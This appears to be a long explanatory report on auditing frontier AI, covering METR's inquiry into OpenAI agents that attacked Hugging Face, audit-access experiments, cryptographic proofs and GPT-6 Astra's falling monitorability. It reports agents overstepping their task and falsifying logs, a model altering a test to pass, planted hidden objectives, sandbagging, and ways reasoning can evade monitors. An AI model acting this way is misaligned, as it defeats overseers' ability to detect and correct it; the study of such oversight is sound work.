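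OpenAI eventually supplied about 1,300 unredacted transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Nine OpenAI researchers also answered questions in some depth. The chains of thought let METR study why agents joined an attack that many of them recognised as outside their task. This evidence would no longer be available if models stopped reasoning in readable text.

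METR's first two visits relied on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out in a draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited the researchers back. It gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search, some of which they had already seen. They learned only on this third visit that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the group's work. If the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned, METR would have had much less complete evidence and would have misunderstood part of it.

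METR also tested whether the larger set was complete by taking 100 of the agents' messages at random and trying to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. It estimated that agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the message-board activity, but that the set captured only a little more than 90% of what they did there because individual transcripts had gaps. An auditor can use this kind of check even when the audited company supplies all the data. About 7% of the transcripts contained small entries that agents had falsified. METR found no sign of larger tampering, but sufficiently skilful tampering might have left no trace.

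### Too much for people to read

The transcripts were often many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Even if they had averaged only one million, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read 1,300 of them, which is more than 30 years of full-time work. Hiring more auditors would help, but not enough to make reading everything practical.

METR therefore delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made mistakes that took some time to catch, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. They also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than METR could check thoroughly. OpenAI, the company under investigation, had built GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. METR saw no specific evidence that the model lied in its analysis, but could not rule this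 out.

Using a second model from a different developer would have been an obvious precaution, although OpenAI might have refused to let another company's system process its confidential transcripts. Auditors under SB 315 could face the same problem, which the law does not mention.

### What OpenAI could remove

METR had secured the right to describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the published report. The private version contained more than 100 passages of the agents' original reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to quote at most 30 of them, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

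Without a statement like this, readers cannot tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a damaging fact. SB 315 requires the developer to explain its redactions, but it does not give the auditor an explicit right to say publicly whether she thinks they hide anything important. Legislators could add that right while giving up little secrecy.

METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with developers and worried that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It says these concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. This pressure came from its need for access rather than from fees. An auditor with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about future invitations, as long as the company could not replace her.

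OpenAI also published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which states that the company brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. METR did not see that report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of METR's task.

An SB 315 audit would have covered different ground.

| | METR's investigation | Annual audit under SB 315 |
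|---|---|---|
| Basis | OpenAI's invitation | State law |
| Main question | What the agents did and why | Whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework |
| Safeguards and internal controls | Excluded | Included |
| Payment | None, apart from free use of OpenAI's models | Developer pays |
| Access | Data that OpenAI supplied | All materials reasonably necessary |
| Redaction | Any non-public information except the general terms of the work | Trade secrets, security-sensitive material and anything the law protects |

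An Illinois auditor could examine whether OpenAI had followed its own rules for testing powerful models internally, a question METR had agreed not to assess. But the auditor would have no duty to find out why agents had attacked another company, and might arrive months after the attack. SB 315 requires developers to keep audit reports and the full text of redacted documents, but not to preserve agents' logs or a working copy of a model after an incident. A law meant to make AI systems auditable by design would probably need to require both.

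### Grading how much an audit proves

"Audit" can describe METR's six days, an annual compliance review or a permanent team with access to everything. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit justifies. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take some of the company's statements on trust. At the second, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and look at risks across the organisation. The higher levels move towards continuous verification that would still work if the company tried to deceive its auditors.

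Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They do not think the highest levels are feasible yet. Governments might eventually need them, for example to check that a rival country is complying with an AI agreement.

METR's work was probably close to the first level. METR had deep access to one set of records, but it examined a single incident and had to rely on OpenAI's word on several matters, including that the transcripts were unredacted and that nobody could use the main model. In its report, METR marks these points with phrases like "OpenAI stated", so a careful reader can distinguish them from what METR confirmed. With a grade, a less careful reader could see something similar at a glance.

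SB 315 sets no minimum level. It requires auditors to describe their methods and the kind of information they reviewed, which an expert could use to estimate how demanding an audit was. If Illinois set a minimum level, developers could not satisfy the law with a brief review of documents, and would find it harder to present a weak audit as a strong one. People could still mistake a level for a safety rating, when it only describes how thorough the audit was. A level 2 audit could find that a model is dangerous.

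### Evaluators inside the company, and a federal alternative

The ASSURE Act, a California bill that Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026, would go further than Illinois. It would place state-assigned evaluators inside large frontier developers, defined as those spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it. California's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to make a company disclose information about one.

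In *RTFB*, a close reading of the bill, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the bill would lower the threshold for a frontier model from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵. More developers would therefore have some duties, but the evaluators would examine only those above the spending threshold. He strongly supports the bill, provided that legislators fix its technical problems, and reports that California's attorney general is a co-sponsor. He expects critics to say that it protects the leading companies from competition, but thinks it would put them at a disadvantage because the important restrictions apply only to them.

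Under this plan, the company would no longer choose its evaluator, which was one of the changes that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more truthful. An evaluator already in the building in July 2026 could also have asked for logs while the agents were still running, without first negotiating a list of questions. But an evaluator who works beside a company's staff for months may come to see problems the way they do. The state would also have to find evaluators with the rare skills that Illinois's auditors need.

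Congress could make much of this irrelevant. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a pending federal bill. The company has also published a broader plan for federal regulation, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines. The plan would write the substance of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 into federal law and prevent states from regulating the same matters. It would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the federal government's main body for evaluating frontier models.

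Illinois's emergency management agency can let developers comply with federal rules instead of SB 315, but only if those rules require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. That condition would no longer protect the audits if Congress overrode state law. The audit requirement would then remain only if Congress included it in the federal law, and a law modelled on SB 53 alone would not include it. Even a federal law that included Illinois's audits could stop California from placing its own evaluators inside OpenAI.

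## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

Illinois's audit law does not settle whether an auditor may examine the model itself. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit requires this, because an auditor with only black-box access is limited to a finite number of queries, which can reveal a fault but cannot show that there is none.

An auditor who wants to know whether a language model panders to conservative or liberal users might compare thousands of answers, find no pandering, and still be unable to rule it out. With white-box access, she could train a small program to predict a user's politics from the model's internal numbers. If no such program did better than chance, the model would probably have nothing to base the pandering on. If one did, that would be weaker evidence that the model panders, since a model can carry information it does not use, as some chest X-ray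 networks apparently did.

Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues write in *Auditing AI* that black-box access is "more than enough" in many cases. They compare such an audit to crash-testing a car without inspecting every component. Full access gives an auditor more information, but using it takes more expertise, and a leak would harm the company more.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured the value of access by varying it together with the number of queries an auditor could make and her computing power. Their results depended heavily on what she was looking for.

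### How the experiment worked

Goyal and colleagues replaced the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that takes whatever the auditor is allowed to see and produces a verdict. The size of the probe represents the auditor's computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's answer. At the next level, it also receives the raw score or word probabilities behind the answer. Further levels add the model's hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output.

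For each combination of access, queries and probe size, the team trained probes on cases with known answers and tested them on other cases. They then drew lines joining the combinations that worked equally well. If a line runs from much access and few queries to little access and many queries, a company and an auditor can trade access for queries.

| | Fairness gap | Falsified answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
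| Probe's task | Estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups | Tell whether the developer returned the model's answer to a different input | Tell whether a language model's reply is a lie |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | At most 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
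| Measure | Mean absolute error | AUROC | AUROC |

The classifiers are tiny, with five inputs and fewer than 1,000 weights. The language models have 24 to 72 billion weights.

Mean absolute error is how far the probe's estimates are from the true values on average, whether too high or too low. If a model's average prediction is 0.60 for one group and 0.45 for the other, the gap is 0.15, and a probe that estimates 0.19 is off by 0.04. AUROC is another abbreviation for AUC. Here it is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest reply.

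The team trained probes 64 times for each combination, and its contour charts show the best of the 64 on the test data. This probably overstates somewhat how well the probes would work for a real auditor, who would not know which of her 64 probes was best.

### Fairness and falsified answers

For the fairness gap, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large. Internal access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

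Simple statistics explain most of this. Suppose predictions within each group typically differ from the group's average by 0.3. An auditor who makes n queries, half for each group, and subtracts one average from the other will typically be off by about

2 × 0.3 / √n

which is 0.30 with 4 queries and 0.06 with 100. The gap is a property of the model's outputs, and she can already see those. The same is true of New York's impact ratio.

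Larger probes also cut the error, by 0.02 to 0.10. But an auditor could subtract two averages with very little computation, so this result probably reflects the difficulty of training a probe more than a need for computing power.

In the second task, the developer cheats. When the auditor submits a case, the developer returns the model's response to a different case, chosen so that the prediction flips but the model's confidence stays about the same. A probe given only predictions scored 0.50, no better than chance, however many queries it had, because a false "approve" looks the same as a true one.

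The probe's AUROC depended on what it had access to. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the layer nearest the input added 0.05, and the middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input probably keeps traces of the input that later layers have lost. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe had access to more than the prediction.

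Even with these gains, the average is only about 0.69, so the auditor would still miss a lot of cheating or accuse honest developers. The simulated developer also handed over the genuine internals for the substituted case. A more careful cheat would forge those too, although Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than changing a single answer.

### Detecting lies from unreadable internals

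For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies from language models. In the training examples, the model received an instruction either to be truthful or to deceive, and a user then asked it whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise got right. The researchers gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instruction.

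| AUROC, average over the four models | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. A developer could give an auditor the numbers from that one layer and keep the rest of the model private.

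The amount of access an auditor needed still varied between models. Probes given only the text of the reply scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, and Mistral was the only model on which access to deeper layers kept improving the score. A regulator who set an access rule after testing only Gemma would probably give Mistral's auditor too little access.

Nobody had to interpret the numbers in these layers. The probe is itself a learned network, so the auditor uses one system she cannot read to check another. This weakens the idea that a model is unauditable if its representations are unreadable. Those representations can contain evidence that the model's text lacks, and a law can give auditors access to that evidence without requiring anyone to understand it.

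However, this evidence may not apply to new situations. Goyal and colleagues tried the same probes on three other kinds of lie, in which a model denies knowing something because the user has stated a harmful purpose, picks a different answer under similar pressure, or claims the opposite of its established description of itself. With full access and the most data, probes that averaged 0.99 on familiar lies averaged 0.67 on the new kinds. On the second kind, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance.

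More training data often made these results slightly worse, as did more access for some kinds of lie. A likely reason is that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie. Those effects are absent when a model lies for some other reason.

This is a serious problem for a real audit. An auditor can collect examples of lies she has told a model to tell, but she has few or no confirmed examples of lies nobody asked for, which are the ones she worries about. A regulator could learn little about those from a score of 0.99 in her report. Her probe works even if she doesn't understand what it responds to, but understanding that would help her judge whether it detects dishonesty or just obedience to an instruction.

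### The 2025 auditing game

An auditor of a frontier model may have to find a problem without knowing what it is. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one group plants a secret behaviour in a model and other groups try to find it.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue the objective of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to API access, in effect black-box access, did not.

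The result fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but one team's failure is weak evidence. The game also cannot separate the value of having the weights from the value of having the training data. If the data revealed the objective, the result would support requiring better records rather than access to the weights.

Auditing games with human teams are hard to repeat, because a team that knows the answer cannot play again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore automated the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. Combining two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess produced 56 models. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour, and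 it succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool that gets the model to continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a tool that gets the model to write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a tool that starts many of the model's replies for it | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a tool that alters the model's internals to make it more honest | 22.3% |

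The three best tools need no access to a model's internals. Tools that read or altered internals helped somewhat with the easiest models, but were slightly worse than chat alone on the models trained most strongly not to confess. These models matter most if future systems hide problems well.

The internals often contained useful clues. One behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that merely returns the expected test answers. A tool for reading internals picked out features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. The "honesty" tool led models to report faults they did not have, which the agent then wasted time investigating.

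In a few cases, internal access made a large difference. With chat alone, the agent identified one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. It succeeded in 8 attempts with one tool that reads internals and in 14 with another, but in 15 with each of two of the black-box tools.

These results don't show that auditors can do without white-box access. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger agent might make better use of the clues. The planted behaviours came from short, narrow training, so they may differ from faults that develop during ordinary training. In another 2025 game that Sheshadri and colleagues mention, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

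But the results do show that "black-box access" is too vague for a statute. The term can cover permission to make a model continue raw text or write the user's next message, since neither exposes any weights, but a member of the public in a chat window can't do either. With a tool that used either permission many times, the agent succeeded in more than half of its attempts instead of about a third.

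### Keeping trade secrets during an audit

Companies' main reason for refusing access is that an auditor might leak what she learns. Cen and colleagues think a description of the training procedure is more likely to reveal trade secrets than the training data or the finished model. Black-box access carries some risk too, because an outsider with unlimited queries could in theory reconstruct the model. They suggest that a cap on queries may be appropriate, but a low cap would hurt fairness audits, which depend most on queries.

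Casper and colleagues propose several ways to let auditors study a model without getting a copy of it. A developer can run the auditor's programs on its own servers and return only the results. The auditor can first write and debug those programs on a mock model that she may inspect freely. This needs careful design, because some results reveal more than they seem to. Certain products of weights and internal values could let someone reconstruct the rest of the weights, even though a few weights on their own may reveal little. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests.

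Alternatively, the auditor can work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities in this way. Confidentiality contracts and penalties can deter the auditor from disclosing what she remembers after she leaves. Developers already accept a similar risk from their own staff. Staff may be more likely than auditors to take secrets to a competitor, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

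A secure room protects the company but doesn't guarantee the auditor much access. METR's researchers worked inside OpenAI's offices and still could not query the main model in the Hugging Face incident. A law that lets a developer insist on its own premises should also specify what the auditor can do there.

### Proving a result about a hidden model

Cryptography offers a way to check some claims about a model without seeing it at all. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, showed how a company could keep its weights and training data secret, though not the model's overall design, and still prove facts about them. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) applies the idea to a bank whose regulator wants to know whether its credit-risk scores really come from the declared model. In outline, such an audit has three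 steps:

1. The bank commits to its model. It publishes a short code computed from the weights, which reveals nothing about them but would no longer match if the bank switched to a different model.
2. The auditor sends test applications. The bank returns the scores, along with a proof that the committed model produced them from those applications.
3. The auditor runs a checking program on the proof. It accepts only if the calculation was correct, apart from a negligible chance of error.

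The auditor can check the proof without repeating the whole calculation because of some surprisingly simple algebra. A neural network mostly computes long sums, and a method called sumcheck lets her verify one by looking at very little of it. Take a sum of only four terms, the values of

g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy

when x and y are each 0 or 1. The terms are 1, 1, 3 and 6, so the bank claims a total of 11. It then adds up the terms over y alone and sends the resulting formula, 2 + 7x. The auditor checks that this gives 2 and 9 for x = 0 and x = 1, which add up to 11. She picks a random x, say 5, where the formula gives 37.

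Now the bank has to justify 37. It sends g(5, y) = 11 + 15y, which gives 11 for y = 0 and 26 for y = 1, and these add up to 37. She picks a random y, say 4, and gets 71. Finally, she checks this one value against the data the bank committed to: g(5, 4) = 1 + 10 + 60 = 71.

If the bank had falsely claimed 12, it would have needed a false formula, such as 2 + 8x, to pass the first check. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so at a random x the false formula almost certainly gives the wrong value. At x = 5 it gives 42, so the bank has to defend 42 in the next round and fails at the end. Each round halves the problem, so a sum of a billion terms needs about 30 rounds. Further techniques hide the numbers the bank sends during these rounds.

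A proof like this would prevent the falsified answers in Goyal and colleagues' second task. The bank could not pass off the score for one application as the score for another, and the auditor would not need to see any hidden layers.

### What the proofs cost

Proofs of this kind were very slow for language models until recently. *DiFR* (2025) cites a general-purpose system that took about 2,646 seconds for each token from a model with 7 billion weights. Systems designed for language models are much faster. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists zkLLM, a 2024 system that handles a 2,048-token prompt on a 13-billion-weight model in just over 13 minutes. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a system that proves how well a trained model performs on text an auditor chooses, and its proofs take under half a second to check.

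Two systems from 2026 handle larger models. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes his own system and compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve.

| System | Largest model | What one proof covers | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | A 2,048-token prompt | 803 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | A 512-token test | 131 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
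| FlashProve | 401 billion | By default, one token following a 1,024-token passage | About 9 seconds, averaged over a batch | Yes |

The systems ran on different hardware and prove different things, so the times give only a rough comparison.

A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that FlashProve costs 71 to 93 times as much as ordinary prompt processing. Few companies would pay to prove every answer they sell, but an audit needs far fewer proofs. At Solberg's figure of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, proving the results of a 1,000-question test would cost about $64 and occupy one graphics processor for 26 hours, so cost is no longer a good reason to refuse such an audit for models of this size.

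Keeping a model's weights secret is harder with proofs that take little computation. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal all of them, so Solberg recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. Its proofs are large too, at about 135 megabytes for 4,096 tokens. Memory also limits what provers can handle. Xia and colleagues could not prove one step of further training on a 13-billion-weight model with a 40-gigabyte processor, but they could with an 80-gigabyte one.

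The proofs also apply to a slightly different model from the one companies normally run. Ordinary models use rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results can vary with the hardware and the number of simultaneous users. Sable and FlashProve replace this with exact whole-number arithmetic. On one set of texts, Sable's version of a 32-billion-weight model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. The proofs therefore cover the model customers use only if the company serves them the whole-number version.

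Song proposes to avoid this by proving random samples of the original calculation. At the default settings, however, a company could skip almost half the work and still pass, and stricter settings require more computation.

Even a perfect proof that a model passed a test is only as informative as the test itself. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) warn that a model can pass a certified test and still perform badly on fresh data, so they want test data that is independent of the model and its training. In practice, the developer should commit to its model before it learns the test questions.

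A proof of test scores lets the auditor trust black-box results, but Casper and colleagues argue that such results cannot rule out a hidden fault. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' method is more general and lets a company prove the result of any agreed calculation on its model. In principle, that calculation could be a lie-detecting probe, and the auditor would learn the probe's score without seeing the hidden layers. But Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested their method on image classifiers and simple recommender systems, and proving that the company ran the probe correctly would not make the probe better at recognising unfamiliar lies.

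## GPT-6 Astra and reasoning that cannot be read

Auditors cannot yet rely on probes or proofs for the largest language models, so much of today's oversight depends on a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which was much more capable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and appeared to misbehave less. But it wrote down less of its reasoning, which OpenAI acknowledged made it substantially harder to monitor. A regulator able to block the release would have had to choose between the better model and the one that was easier to monitor.

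### Why written reasoning helps overseers

Most language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed series of layers and then choose one token. The model adds that token to the text and runs through its layers again to choose the next. In an ordinary transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones within a run, so a late layer's result can get back to an early layer only as a written token. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, conclude that a model must write down some of its reasoning when a task takes enough steps in sequence, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers.

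Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives another reason to trust this text in *An Alien Mind* (2026). When OpenAI trains a model to reason, it rewards good results but tries not to supervise the reasoning itself, so Pachocki says the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo) describes a model that wrote of its plan to "fudge" a software test, then altered the test so that the existing code would pass. METR used chains of thought to work out why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), OpenAI has said that its monitoring system would probably have caught those agents if it had been running.

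A chain of thought is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Davies and Bearman describe three ways it can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test.

| Problem | What happens | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | The model settles on an answer, then writes plausible reasons for it | Add a cue that changes the answer, and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
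| Scaffolding | Writing gives the model time to compute, but the words do not reflect what it computes | Alter the text and see whether performance falls as expected |
| Steganography | The choice of words carries information that a reader cannot see | Reword the text without changing its meaning, and see whether performance falls |

A rationalising model's chain of thought, like a post-hoc explanation of a credit decision, can sound reasonable and still omit what determined the outcome.

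### Latent reasoning and recurrent depth

A token is a single choice from a fixed vocabulary, while the layer that produces it may hold thousands of numbers. In latent reasoning, the model feeds those numbers back in as its next input instead of writing a token. It can do this many times before it writes anything a person could read.

A model with recurrent depth still writes tokens, but it runs some of its layers repeatedly before each one. If a 60-layer model runs its middle 20 layers three times, its input passes through 100 layers before the next token appears, although the developer stores the weights of only 60. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that this gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model but also reduces the model's need to write notes to itself. Researchers use "neuralese" to mean reasoning in a form that people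 cannot reliably understand.

### Better results and fewer flags

The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the model with Sol on dozens of tests, including these.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar puzzles) | 7.8% | 99.9% |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
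| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (an independent mix of tests) | 60.9 | 61.2 |

Astra also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous bound of 240. The gains were uneven, as the last row of the table shows. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) called Astra the best model he had used but noted that it was not far ahead of its rivals on broad independent indexes.

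To compare how often Astra and Sol misbehave, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had each model continue them in a simulation. A monitoring program flagged misbehaviour and graded its severity from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 flags at severity 3 for Astra and 73 for Sol, or 53% fewer for Astra, and none at severity 4 for either model.

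OpenAI identified this misbehaviour by judging the models' chains of thought, which had become less informative, so part of the fall could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious cases, Sol had about 81 in total. Astra would have had just as many if the monitor caught only 42% of Astra's.

Other tests suggest that much of the improvement is real. In simulated workplaces, OpenAI counted outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. Astra caused an unwanted outcome in 3.4% of cases and Sol in 18.8%. With the instructions users get by default, the rates were 3.0% and 8.0%.

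Outside evaluators were more cautious. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra and found that the model often wrote that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence about how Astra would behave elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

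### The fall in monitorability

Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes and does. OpenAI measures it by giving the model a task and asking a second model, the monitor, a question about what happened. The question might be whether a planted hint influenced the model's answer, or whether the model cheated on a programming task. OpenAI already knows the right response to the question, so it can score the monitor.

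| What the monitor sees | Its performance on Astra compared with Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Worse at most lengths of reasoning, though the gap narrows as the reasoning gets longer |
| Actions and final answers only | Better |
| Everything | Worse at most lengths |

OpenAI found that this was mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed, and sometimes wrote none. When Astra wrote at length, most of the difference disappeared. But in one test on health questions, other people's opinions shifted Astra's answers, while its written reasoning gave grounds that seemed independent of those opinions. This fits Davies and Bearman's description of rationalisation.

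Watching a model's actions alone is enough to catch many destructive acts, but it doesn't fully replace reading the model's reasoning. If a model does badly on a safety test, its actions may not show whether it lacked the ability or failed on purpose.

The UK AI Security Institute measured how much mathematics the models could do without written reasoning. It estimated that Astra could solve 30.9-minute problems half the time, and Sol 3.6-minute problems. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that such figures measure how much reasoning a model could do unseen, not how much it actually hides.

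The institute also found that Astra's raw reasoning was more compressed than Sol's and contained more unclear phrases. Ordinary customers see only summaries of that reasoning, and up to 80% of those summaries were missing from the institute's longest simulated hacking runs. An outside auditor without special access would therefore have had even less to read.

When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, though apparently not on tasks hard enough to require written reasoning.

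### The dispute over the cause

Shortly before the release, *The Information*, a technology publication, reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had built Astra with recurrent depth. Kahn (2026) describes the reaction in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about rivals copying the technique and taking it further.

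Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", OpenAI's 2023 model. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny that Astra used recurrence. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

OpenAI's written position is narrower than this exchange suggests. The company is "quite confident" that architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, which is its ability to follow instructions about how it reasons, such as using only lower-case letters. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. But OpenAI also attributes the fall in monitorability to Astra's ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. Recurrent depth would be expected to improve that ability, and the system card does not rule out architecture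 as a cause of it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* applies the denial to the whole decline, which OpenAI did not do.

Pachocki blames three developments. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software, some of which developers have to supervise. They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Better initial training also makes them more capable before they write anything.

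Other companies' models offer some support for his view. Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns, according to Davies and Bearman. If these models are ordinary transformers, something other than recurrent depth must be making monitoring harder, but their architectures are not public either.

Redwood Research considers the cause unclear, but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly. It estimates that ordinary models would take years to double in depth. Nobody outside OpenAI can determine whether depth did contribute significantly, because the company has not published the depth of either Astra or GPT-4.

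### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a precise measure of this depth, called opaque serial depth. It is the longest series of computing steps a model can take between one point that people can read and the next. A step is an operation on two numbers, such as adding or multiplying them, or a simple function of one number. Operations that can run at the same time count as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, one to add both pairs and one to add the two sums. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

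A function can often be computed in more than one way, and the definition uses the shallowest computation of reasonable size. That computation is usually impossible to find, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper limit from the network as built. Their simplest example has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output.

- First hidden layer: multiply by a weight (1 step) and replace negative numbers with zero (1 step), for a total of 2.
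- Second hidden layer: multiply (1), add four products (2) and replace negative numbers with zero (1), for a total of 4.
- Output: multiply (1) and add four products (2), for a total of 3.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. If this tiny network worked like a language model, its output would stand for a word and become its next input.

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Runs ten times and writes a word each time | 9 |
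| Runs its second hidden layer three times before each word (recurrent depth) | 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 17 |
| Runs ten times, passing on the raw number and writing only at the end (latent reasoning) | 10 × 9 = 90 |

The first design does as much computing as the last, but a reader can check on it every nine steps.

For real models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper limits of 4,490 for a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights and 11,662 for one with 27 billion. Developers can therefore make an ordinary transformer much larger without making it much deeper. Redwood Research gives an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

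depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ w + log₂ t + 17)

Here w is how many numbers represent each token inside the model, t is the length of the text in tokens, and both logarithms are rounded up. A hypothetical model with 60 layers, a w of 4,096 and a maximum text length of about a million tokens has a depth of 60 × (48 + 20 + 17) = 5,100. Running every layer twice raises this to 10,200. If the model took 1,000 latent steps before writing, its depth would be 5.1 million. By Redwood's count, no open-source model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000.

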